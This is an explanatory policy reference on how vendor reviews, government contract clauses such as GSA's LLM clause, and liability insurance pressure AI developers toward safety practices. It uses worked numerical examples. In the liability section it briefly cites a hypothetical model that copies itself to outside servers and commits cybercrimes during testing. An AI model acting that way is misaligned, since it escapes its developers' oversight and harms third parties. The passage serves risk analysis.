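# Corporate buyers, government purchasers and insurers as sources of pressure for AI safety

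## How buyers and insurers can influence an AI developer

Buyers and insurers influence AI developers through contracts. A buyer can make safety practices a condition of the sale, and an insurer can make them a condition of cover or charge more if they are missing. These practices include testing a model for dangerous abilities, securing its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), monitoring how people use it and reporting incidents. No law has to require these practices, but the pressure works only if the business a developer would otherwise lose is worth more than the practices cost.

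A developer is an organisation that trains a model or substantially modifies it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or builds it into a product, as many software companies do with another company's model. Institutional buyers are companies, public bodies and other organisations that, unlike individual subscribers, buy AI through a formal process in which lawyers and security staff read the contract. Some, such as banks and hospitals, are also regulated customers, whose own regulators expect them to check their suppliers. Insurers sell developers and deployers protection against losses. Before agreeing to provide cover, they assess the risk, which is called underwriting, and can ask many of the same questions as a buyer.

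### From a bank's regulator to the model developer

Banking is a good example of this because US bank regulators publish what they expect and at least one large bank publishes what it demands of its suppliers. One such requirement is that a supplier tell its customer promptly when something goes wrong.

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023 by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, holds a bank as responsible for work it hands to an outside company as for work it does itself. The agencies therefore want banks to look at a supplier's incident reporting before signing a contract. They also describe contract terms under which the supplier promptly discloses a breach, estimates its effect on the bank and its customers, and says how it will respond.

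Under JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), a supplier must notify the bank when an incident affects the bank's data or the services it buys. A flow-down clause also obliges the supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. An earlier version (JPMorgan Chase, 2022) applied every requirement to any subcontractor with access to the bank's confidential information or systems. Suppose a supplier sells software that summarises loan files by sending them to an AI developer's model. The developer then has access to confidential information, so the software company needs it to promise prompt notice of incidents. Without that promise, the company risks breaking its own promise to the bank.

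That last step is the weakest. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* distinguishes AI that is an incidental tool of the supplier's trade, which the financial firm may not need to know about, from AI on which the service depends so heavily that its provider counts as a subcontractor. Contract terms are clearly needed only for the second kind and for AI that both does the work and checks it. A supplier has some room to argue about which kind it uses, and a small software company cannot dictate terms to a large developer.

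Regulatory pressure on banks is also weaker than it sounds. The 2023 guidance is not binding, and in September 2026 the agencies proposed to replace it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new text would drop the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's own "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks would stay liable for what suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities. The 2023 text stands for now, and Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies are taking comments until December 16. Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* describes a separate rule that makes it harder for examiners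 to issue a formal criticism (a "matter requiring attention") and requires them to put material financial risks first. If banks expect less criticism over their supplier files, they have less reason to press their suppliers.

### What has to be true for the pressure to work

A buyer can get a developer to adopt a safety practice only if the buyer asks for it, can check that the developer follows it, would refuse to buy without it, and provides enough of the developer's income to matter.

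It isn't clear that buyers ask to see an AI developer's tests for dangerous abilities. JPMorgan's list of changes to its requirements for 2025 covers encryption, passwords, penetration testing and much else but doesn't mention AI, although the 2022 text had a general clause that applied the requirements to new technologies. Regulators haven't prompted banks to ask, either. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April guidance on the quantitative models that banks rely on, excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. Banking Exchange's *US banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI adoption* describes the agencies as gathering information under existing frameworks, including on third-party risk, rather than writing rules for AI.

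It is harder for buyers to check that a supplier meets their requirements than to set them. They usually rely on audit rights and independent auditors' reports on the supplier's controls. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank whose supplier refuses site visits or withholds information should record the gap and then add controls of its own, find other evidence or consider a different supplier. Banks also have this problem outside AI. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' view that core service providers, the firms that run banks' central account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency. It is presumably even harder to get information about a model developer two contracts away. Buyers also don't always insist on proof. In its 2025 update, JPMorgan Chase kept suppliers' underlying duties but removed wording that called for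 evidence that they had followed its rules on keeping and destroying data, and for validation that they had used the data only as agreed.

Banks could share the work of checking suppliers. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a plan for an independent body that would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines. One competent checker might learn more than banks would from hundreds of separate questionnaires, but only about what the standard covers.

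A buyer can also threaten to leave. For a bank with little bargaining power, the agencies suggest working out what risk would remain under the contract on offer and, if it is too much, using another supplier, doing the work in-house or negotiating jointly with other organisations. These options are more credible when several models would do the job, because the software company can then swap one for another. If the software company has built its product around one model, or that model is clearly the best, leaving hurts the bank more than the developer. In WatersTechnology's *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it’s too late*, the veteran risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey calls exit plans a crucial safeguard. They also make a threat to leave easier to carry out.

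Even a strict buyer with an exit plan may provide only a tiny share of a developer's revenue. Buyers' influence depends on the combined share of revenue from all those who require the same practice, so five banks that make the same demand may achieve more than ten banks that each make a different one.

### Liability, premiums and moral hazard

Insurers affect a different part of the developer's finances, its liability. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A company can pay an insurer a yearly premium to take on part of that burden. The insurer pays claims up to the policy limit, and the company pays anything above the limit or outside the policy's terms.

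A hypothetical developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would make it liable for $80m in damages, and its insurance policy has a $50m limit. The insurer's expected payout is $0.5m a year (1% of $50m), and the developer's expected uninsured liability is $0.3m a year (1% of the other $30m). If a safety practice cuts the chance of the accident by two-thirds, the developer saves $0.2m a year in expected uninsured liability and the insurer saves about $0.33m in expected payouts. If the insurer notices the improvement and passes on most of its saving, the premium might fall by $0.3m.

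If the insurer doesn't notice the practice, the developer has less reason to adopt it. The practice would have been worth about $0.53m a year to the developer without insurance, but it is worth only $0.2m with insurance and a premium that doesn't reflect it. This weaker incentive to take care is called moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes its size mainly to the policy limit, because the more the insurer covers, the less the policyholder has at stake. Insurers try to reduce moral hazard by leaving the policyholder to pay part of each loss, pricing each customer's risk individually, monitoring customers, and refusing cover or claims where a customer ignores agreed precautions. Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when these efforts more than make up for the moral hazard, but how often they do is disputed.

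Insurers have commercial reasons to try. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that lower risk allows lower premiums, which win customers, and that after the sale every accident avoided is money the insurer keeps. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, and so has an interest in the argument.)

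A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. If the developer in the example had only $20m beyond its policy, the victims would bear the last $10m of damages, and the developer would have no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

Buyers can use contracts to involve insurers. The Federal Reserve guidance describes contracts that require a supplier to hold specified types and amounts of insurance and to show proof of it, so a developer may have to answer an underwriter's questions to meet a customer's terms.

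### A worked illustration

A small formula puts the two kinds of pressure together. It is an illustration made for this reference, with invented numbers, and comes from no published model. A profit-seeking developer adopts a practice that costs c per year when

d × l × s × R + P + U > c

where:

- R is the developer's yearly revenue;
- s is the share of that revenue from buyers who require the practice;
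- d is the chance that those buyers notice its absence;
- l is the share of their revenue that the developer then loses;
- P is the premium saved;
- U is the fall in expected uninsured liability.

A developer with revenue of $100m might earn 40% of it, or $40m, from buyers who require a safety practice. If the developer doesn't adopt the practice, and there is a 50% chance that these buyers notice and withdraw a quarter of their business, or $10m, the expected loss is $5m a year. Adopting the practice would also save $0.3m in premiums and reduce uninsured liability by $0.2m, as in the insurance example, which brings the total financial incentive to $5.5m a year. That would justify a practice costing $3m but not one costing $8m.

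Because the sales terms are multiplied together, their product is zero if any one of them is zero. If buyers never check, d is zero and their size makes no difference. If customers require nothing, only P and U remain, here $0.5m. With everything else unchanged, any one of three changes would make the $8m practice pay for itself: raising the chance of detection from 50% to above 75%, the share of business lost from 25% to above 37.5%, or the share of revenue from buyers who require the practice from 40% to above 60%.

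The formula overstates the pressure in one respect, since it treats lost revenue as lost profit. If serving those customers costs 40% of what they pay, losing $5m in sales costs the developer only $3m, the total drops to $3.5m, and even the $3m practice is barely worth its cost. On the other hand, the formula ignores that losing a well-known bank might scare off other customers. It also ignores that the developer can respond to a demanding buyer more cheaply by working on d instead of on safety, by writing a polished policy document for people who will never test whether anyone follows it.

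### Protecting the buyer and protecting third parties

The incident-notice requirement that JPMorgan passed on from its regulator covers only incidents that affect the bank's own data or services. It would not oblige the developer to tell anyone if a stranger used the same model to attack a hospital. JPMorgan's other requirements, which cover encryption, access, recovery after an outage and the use of the bank's data, also protect the bank and its customers.

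Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt. In a product accident the victim is a customer, as when one firm's AI coding agent puts a bug into another firm's technology platform and brings systems down. In a non-product accident the victim is a third party. Trout's example is a model that, during testing and before deployment, copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. Market pressure does more to prevent product accidents because customers, unlike third parties, are paying for the product and will pay less if they expect it to harm them. This pressure weakens when customers cannot see how safe a product is, and few buyers can judge a model's safety by looking at it.

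Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, mostly protect third parties. A bank benefits if no model on the market can help criminals break into banks, but it can't secure that benefit by switching suppliers, because criminals can use a model whether or not the bank has a contract with its developer. Each buyer would be paying for protection that everyone enjoys, so each has a reason to let others pay.

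If buyers behind only 5% of revenue require the tests and the other numbers stay the same, the sales term in the formula falls from $5m to about $0.6m and the total to about $1.1m. A $3m testing programme would then no longer pay for itself, but a $3m programme to keep customers' data separate would.

Many practices protect both the buyer and other people to some degree. Keeping intruders out of a developer's systems protects a bank's loan files and may also stop a thief from taking the model's weights, so buyers who care only about their files can help pay for other people's safety. Regulated customers also look slightly beyond their own finances, because bank regulators want them to consider whether a supplier has identified possible harm to consumers.

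A liability insurer has a reason to care about third parties that a buyer lacks, because it pays damages the developer owes to strangers as well as to customers. Its interest is limited to harms that the policy covers and for which the developer is legally liable, and it stops at the policy limit.

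## Corporate vendor reviews and contracts

In a vendor review, a buyer's security, legal and purchasing staff decide whether to accept a supplier and on what terms. The review is the buyer's main chance to notice that a safety practice is missing and to refuse to buy because of it. In AI, the supplier is often a software company whose product runs on another developer's model. That developer may see only the questions that the software company forwards.

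### From intake to renewal

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), written for US health organisations, has staff justify the use of AI before they approach any supplier. They then evaluate the supplier, negotiate the contract, install and monitor the system, respond to incidents and eventually retire the system.

At intake the buyer also assigns a risk tier, which sets how deep the review goes. A tool that drafts advertising copy might get a short check, while the same model summarising patient records gets a long one. At this stage the developer supplies little more than a description of the product and the data it would handle. The purchase can end here if nobody can justify the use or if the data is too sensitive to share. Shared Assessments' *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), a submission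 to the US Treasury by a membership body for people who review suppliers, reports that banks often class sellers of AI loan-underwriting software as critical and examine them more closely. These tiers depend on how the buyer will use the model, not on what the model can do, so a model that could help someone break into a network might get only a short check if the buyer wants it for advertising copy.

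The supplier then fills in a vendor questionnaire. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which the American civil liberties organisation sends to its own suppliers, has a typical format. For each item, the supplier marks yes, no or not applicable, describes the control behind the answer and points to evidence for it. Some forms adapt to the product. In the questionnaire that US universities share, the AI questions appear only if the supplier reports AI features that it already uses or plans to add within 12 months, so a supplier that overlooks a model built into its product never sees those questions. A buyer can also decide that a wrong answer to certain questions will stop the sale.

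The supplier backs up its answers with audit reports, certificates, test summaries and documentation of the model. Banks buying loan-underwriting software ask for more, according to Shared Assessments, including quantitative studies to show that the software doesn't discriminate, and the bank's own model specialists sometimes do the checking. Missing evidence can stop a sale, but buyers often go ahead without it. Shared Assessments found that suppliers' materials tend not to fully explain what an AI system can do and what data it uses, and that banks accept some lack of transparency as a risk.

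Lawyers then write the reviewers' requests into the contract. Even when the security staff are satisfied, a sale can fail at this point because the two sides can't agree who pays if something goes wrong. After signing, the supplier must give the buyer new audit reports, notices of incidents and whatever performance figures the contract specifies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise buyers to track whether a supplier fixes the serious problems that its auditors find. If the supplier doesn't, the buyer can suspend use or terminate the contract, though by then its staff may depend on the product.

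When a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer can decline to renew it or add terms that the original lacked. Many older contracts renew automatically, without giving the buyer this chance. Shared Assessments says these "evergreen" contracts are one reason banks can't hold suppliers to their AI rules, because the contracts predate the rules and haven't been amended. Meanwhile, suppliers have added AI to products that banks bought years ago, often with no duty to tell them.

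### What the standard questionnaires cover

Three publishers offer questionnaires that many buyers share. Shared Assessments publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, which is common in finance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI-CAIQ for AI systems. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, publishes HECVAT, the form for universities.

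Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* page lists 21 risk areas, including AI. The wording of the questions isn't public because companies pay $7,000 a year for them, but the standards they are tied to make their subject matter fairly clear. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* (2025) adds references to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so that buyers can assess a supplier's AI for fairness, transparency and accountability. The SIG also maps to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework and to the bank regulators' 2023 guidance on suppliers.

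The AI-CAIQ is more open. Each control (a policy, procedure or technical measure) comes with self-assessment questions and a space for justification and evidence, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's page for the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The controls come from the alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Its current version has 247 controls in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Most would suit any cloud service. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* indexes a slightly older edition, in which 24 of 243 controls concern data security and privacy, 21 encryption and its keys, and 19 identity and access, compared with 13 for model security.

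EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT) is free to universities and their suppliers. SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing vendor reviews, counts 321 questions in the toolkit, including 32 on AI and 69 on privacy (*HECVAT 4.0*, 2025).

The table covers the 13 model-security controls behind the AI-CAIQ and the 22 topics SaltyCloud uses to describe HECVAT's AI requirements. Each appears under its main subject, though a few could fit in more than one row.

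| Main subject | AI-CAIQ, model-security controls | HECVAT, AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Security against attack or misuse of access | 8 | 11 |
| Privacy and use of data | 0 | 4 |
| Reliability and human control | 2 | 3 |
| Governance and documentation | 3 | 4 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous abilities | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| Theft of model weights | 0 | 0 |

Some of the topics with zeros are still partly addressed. Privacy has a separate section in both questionnaires. SaltyCloud lists bias controls among the things HECVAT's AI questions evaluate, though none of HECVAT's topics is mainly about bias, and the Cloud Security Alliance mentions bias in its advice on audits.

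Theft of weights also gets some indirect attention. Controls on encryption and access apply to a file of weights as they do to any other file, if the supplier treats it as within their scope. The alliance's guidelines on incident plans mention the exposure of model parameters. The controls for the model file itself mostly guard against tampering. Under one of them, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the model and compares it later, which would reveal changes to the weights but not copying.

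No item in either column is about misaligned behaviour, meaning a model pursuing ends that its developer and user didn't intend. A few HECVAT topics would still limit the damage from such behaviour: a way to switch AI features off quickly, human approval before sensitive actions, and limits on which tools a model may call. Universities presumably want these precautions because models make mistakes and attackers manipulate them.

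Questions about dangerous model abilities are harder to find in vendor reviews. The closest example is a recommendation in the alliance's guidelines that customers request evidence of "model safety measures". A determined buyer could use it to ask whether the developer has tested its model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the recommendation doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or which results should worry a buyer, so a supplier could satisfy it by describing its content filters.

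The guidelines also leave customers little to check for themselves. The advice to customers is "not applicable" for 10 of the 13 model-security controls. One of the other three tells customers to demand verifiable evidence of integrity controls from the company that provides the application, which may not have trained the model. The remaining two concern performance targets and the customer's tolerance for the risks of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The alliance has separate instructions for developers, in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), and customers depend on developers having followed them.

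### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

Many suppliers would rather hand over an independent report than answer hundreds of questions. The most familiar such report is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the supplier's controls as of one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

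A SOC 2 report is good evidence of practices such as removing former employees' access to customer data, but it doesn't evaluate what a model can do or how it behaves. Its usefulness for judging the security of model weights depends on its scope, which the supplier defines. A developer's report might cover the service that handles customer requests but not the research computers where staff train and store new models. A clean opinion would then give the buyer no information about how hard those models would be to steal. A buyer has to read the report's description of the system to find out what it covers.

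ISO/IEC 42001 is specific to AI, but it sets requirements for an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it runs its AI work. Shared Assessments describes the standard as covering oversight from data collection through training and deployment to monitoring. A certificate shows that an outside body has checked the management system, but not that any particular model is safe. Two developers could both be certified even if one tests each new model for dangerous abilities and the other has followed a documented process and decided not to.

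HITRUST, which certifies security in health care and other industries, offers an AI security certification to companies that provide AI systems. The certification requires them to restrict access to their models, which is relevant to preventing theft. But HITRUST warns that cybersecurity is only one of the risks of AI and that certified organisations still have to deal with the others.

The certificates and questionnaires also overlap, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the older security standard ISO/IEC 27001 among the foundations of its controls. A supplier that sends both ISO certificates and the questionnaire may have given the buyer much the same assurance three times.

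### The main contract terms

Audit rights let a buyer inspect a supplier's records or premises, or at least obtain independent reports on them. In practice, a large bank may send its own people, while a small company will usually have to accept a standard SOC 2 report. A buyer entitled only to standard reports cannot check safety practices that no such report covers, such as testing for dangerous abilities.

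Notice of model changes matters more in AI than in most software. A hospital may spend two months testing how well a model summarises its records, only for the developer to replace the model the following week and make the results out of date. A contract can require the supplier to give warning, to keep the old version running for a fixed time, or to let the buyer leave without penalty. A supplier whose product runs on another company's model then needs the same promise from that developer. Shared Assessments' account of banks' contracts emphasises data use and security instead. Suppliers may not use the bank's data in their models or train on its users' data without permission, and the contract must allow for future security requirements.

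A supplier's duty to report incidents depends on how the contract defines an incident. The usual definition covers unauthorised access to the customer's data or an interruption of the service. If an AI agent deletes files it had permission to edit, the event fits neither description well. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance takes a broader view and advises both suppliers and customers to plan for manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and harmful outputs. A buyer that added this list to its contract's definition would be told about more kinds of problems with a model, but still only when they affected its own service.

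Indemnities and liability caps determine who pays for losses. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the buyer, such as a claim that a model's output infringes a copyright. A cap limits the total the supplier owes, commonly to an amount based on the past year's fees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a records tool and the cap equals one year's fees. Each year there is a 1% chance of an error that costs the hospital $3m. The expected loss is $30,000 a year, of which the supplier bears $2,000 and the hospital $28,000. Under this contract alone, the supplier has almost no financial reason to prevent the error.

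A fault in a shared model, however, can affect many customers at once. If 50 hospitals on the same terms suffer the same error, the supplier owes them up to $10m, which is all they pay it in a year. Caps that look trivial individually can therefore together give the supplier a real incentive to avoid correlated losses, provided it has the money to pay.

Liability caps also mean that a developer can have a duty to protect a buyer's data without bearing most of the loss if it fails. A software company might accept liability of up to $5m for a breach of a bank's data, while its own contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at $100,000. If the developer causes a breach that costs the bank $5m, the software company recovers $100,000 and bears the other $4.9m.

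The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes sample clauses for commercial contracts and for the agreements that US privacy law requires when a supplier handles patient data. These clauses save small hospitals the cost of drafting their own, and if many hospitals use them, suppliers will repeatedly face the same demands.

### Why regulated customers ask

A regulated customer expects someone to examine its file on each supplier. Shared Assessments' 2024 submission describes US banks extending their rules for quantitative models to software they bought from others. Those rules then rested on 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which gave banks a reason to demand evidence that a supplier's model worked. The newer guidance, from April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, as the previous section noted. A bank that presses a supplier for tests of a language model now has to rely on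 the regulators' supplier guidance and its own policies, which contain much less detail on how to test a model.

Insurers are regulated customers too. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are US state regulators, is piloting a tool for examining how insurers use AI and whether they manage its risks effectively. The association's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin among the participating states. An insurer that expects such an examination has reason to collect the information it will need from its suppliers beforehand.

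European rules go further into the supply chain. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, requires them to identify the technology suppliers they depend on. All but the smallest firms must also assess their risks after each major change in their systems. A bank can't assess a change it doesn't know about, so the law gives it a strong reason to insist that suppliers tell it when they replace one model with another.

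The EU AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that score applicants for credit, to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A deployer would struggle to fulfil them without documentation from its supplier. Shared Assessments warns that suppliers may withhold even high-level information about a model as a trade secret, which leaves a bank answerable for a system it doesn't understand.

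All these rules lead buyers to ask about their own operations and customers. A bank examiner, for example, checks whether the bank can keep running and treats borrowers fairly. None of these rules requires a buyer to ask whether the model could help an outsider build a weapon.

### Refusals, standard answers and pooled demands

On a university security mailing list, Feldman (2021), in *HECVAT*, described many struggles with suppliers that wouldn't complete the questionnaire and took refusal as a red flag. These suppliers tended to be new to the market or to higher education and to have immature security programmes. This suggests that the questionnaire does identify some weak suppliers, at least through their refusal to complete it.

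A refusal may not stop the purchase. In the same discussion, Powell (2021), writing from Williams College in *HECVAT*, pointed out that the IT office may lack the authority to deny another department the software it wants. Powell's remedy was to meet the supplier and ask practical questions about logins and activity logs, since poor answers could justify looking for a different supplier. These two people's experiences predate the current wave of AI products and can't show how often reviews block a sale.

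Review scores are also easy to overrate. The classroom software company Socrative publishes its HECVAT results, and Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* reports 89% on the general evaluation, 92% on the most important questions and 83% on privacy. The workbook calculates these figures from Socrative's own responses, so they measure how well a supplier's description of itself matches the answers universities want. A score of 89% would predict good security only if the descriptions are accurate and the questions are the right ones. To find out, someone would have to compare the scores of a sample of suppliers with their later breaches.

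Many buyers lack the staff to check the descriptions. The announcement for EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), a webinar held in August, says that reviewing the answers can require significant time and expertise, and that staff have begun to explore using generative AI to do it. Suppliers can use the same tools to write their answers. If both sides do so, the exchange takes less work but isn't necessarily more informative, unless buyers spend the time they save on examining evidence.

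A large developer has less need to refuse than a start-up, because it can set the terms. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers every university the same completed HECVAT on demand, with answers the company has approved in advance. This saves work on both sides and gives a small college information it could not have obtained alone, but a college that dislikes an answer cannot negotiate and must either accept the service as it is or go elsewhere.

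Shared questionnaires are usually said to pool buyers' demands, but the combined sales at risk can still be too small to pay for expensive testing. According to SaltyCloud, EDUCAUSE lists more than 250 institutions that use one such questionnaire, the HECVAT. The University of Massachusetts system advises its suppliers to keep a completed form ready, including an account of how their AI features work. If each of 250 universities paid the previous section's developer, which has $100m in revenue, $10,000 a year, one university's demand would put only $1,250 of sales at risk, assuming the same 50% chance that buyers notice a missing practice and the same loss of a quarter of their business. All 250 together would put about $312,500 at risk. That is easily enough to make the developer fill in a form, but far less than the $3m cost of a testing programme.

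Even this overstates the effect, since universities share the questions but decide separately. HECVAT lets each institution choose its own weights and non-negotiable items. If 50 universities insist on human approval for sensitive actions and another 50 insist on deletion of their data, each demand has the backing of only 50 buyers. Universities have also lost a central index of completed questionnaires, which closed in July 2025 because, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, many of the questionnaires were out of date. Institutions now ask suppliers directly for a current copy.

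Shared questionnaires are most useful for spreading a new question. The Cloud Security Alliance increased its controls from 243 to 247 in its latest revision. One more question, asking whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, would reach every supplier that completes the form. Developers that already run such tests could answer with almost no extra work. Those that don't would lose sales only if buyers made a yes a condition of purchase, and most buyers themselves benefit too little from the tests to turn down a product they want.

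## Government purchasing rules for AI

A government can put the same terms into every contract that its agencies sign through a central purchasing body, whereas universities that share a questionnaire still decide separately what to insist on. In the United States that body is the General Services Administration (GSA). Since October 19, 2026, its standard terms have included clause 552.239-7001 of the GSA acquisition regulation (GSAR), which covers large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and most AI agents.

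GSA put the clause into effect before finishing the formal process for changing that regulation. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a class deviation, which remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a rulemaking with another round of public comment. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, must now use the clause in new contracts. Under GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that now contains the clause, they can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, so an agency's older AI purchases can continue without it. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from.

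### The White House memos behind the clause

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells agencies in a series of memos how to use and buy AI.

M-25-21, from April 2025, sets minimum practices for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and give the people it affects a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. GSA's compliance plan, for example, provides for extra testing and human review of the face-matching software that Login.gov uses to verify people's identity.

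Its companion memo on buying, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), directs agencies to make sure that the AI they buy is fit for purpose and to track its performance and risks. It replaced OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), which had set purchasing practices specifically for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. GSA based its first draft of the clause on M-25-22, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

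OMB's memo M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It also makes suppliers pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract for noncompliance. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and GSA published the first draft of its contract clause on March 6. The order still applied when *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported on reactions to the final clause in October, so GSA couldn't abandon the principles, however much contractors disliked them.

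The memos bind only agencies, so their requirements reach a developer only if agencies write them into contracts. If the seller is a reseller or uses someone else's model, the seller also has to pass the requirements on for them to reach the developer.

### What the clause requires

The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agent or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and when government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It covers a document assistant that an agency licenses, for example, but normally not contractors' internal use of AI, such as a consultancy's staff drafting invoices with a chatbot. It also doesn't govern how agencies use AI to compare bids, which no federal acquisition rule covers, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

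The prime contractor, the company that signs the contract, remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use its "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and it demonstrates this with attestations from them and records of its own checks. The attestations, like answers to a vendor questionnaire, are self-reported. The June draft had required "due diligence" without mentioning best efforts. Will treats the new wording as stricter, though a promise to try hard to do due diligence is arguably weaker than a promise to do it.

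The prime contractor must also pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but only if they handle government data. For example, if an agency buys a tool that summarises case files and the contractor sends those files to the model developer's servers, the developer has to accept the clause. The clause does not apply to the developer if the contractor downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, because the developer never receives the files.

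Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation to the contracting officer. They would presumably have to report a developer that trained its next model on the agency's case files without permission. But as with JPMorgan Chase's incident terms, they might not have to report a stranger's misuse of the same model.

The term closest to a model safety requirement gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that increases bias, "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes the model's outputs worse or less truthful. The contractor may give this notice after the change, and must judge for itself whether the change is material. If a developer's update made a model more likely to write malware on request, a contractor that resells the model would find out only if the developer said so or the contractor ran its own tests.

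The government also reserves the right to run automated tests on a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. Officials can therefore examine the model itself instead of only reading an auditor's report. But they don't have to test, and "safety" could mean anything from rude answers to help with weapons. Under the March draft, the government could also keep its test questions and methods secret. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected to undisclosed tests in the June version. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but it also leaves contractors little basis for disputing a bad result.

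Tests are most useful before an agency switches models. The March draft called for reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before the old version was withdrawn. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the final clause still combines notice of changes with access to the new version and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends the same combination to private companies but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

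The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example earns $10m of its $100m revenue from federal agencies. If there is a 50% chance that agencies notice a missing safety practice and withdraw a quarter of their business, the developer's expected loss from skipping the practice is $1.25m a year. If every agency would instead suspend the model for the year, the expected loss would be $5m, which is more than the $3m testing programme costs. The right to suspend could therefore give a developer a strong incentive, provided that it believes agencies would use it.

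If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs, the expense of removing the model. GSA capped this liability at 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency had placed a $2m order and removing the model cost $900,000, the contractor would pay at most $500,000 and the agency at least $400,000. The contractor would also lose any remaining income from the order.

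### How the drafts changed

GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and a second on June 17, then issued the final text at the end of September.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI provided or used under the contract | LLMs that process government data | LLMs that the government buys and that process its data |
| Other suppliers | Contractor answers for every "service provider" | Duties flow down according to a supplier's role | Duties flow down to subcontractors that handle government data |
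| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Foreign-control terms, with exceptions for some open models |
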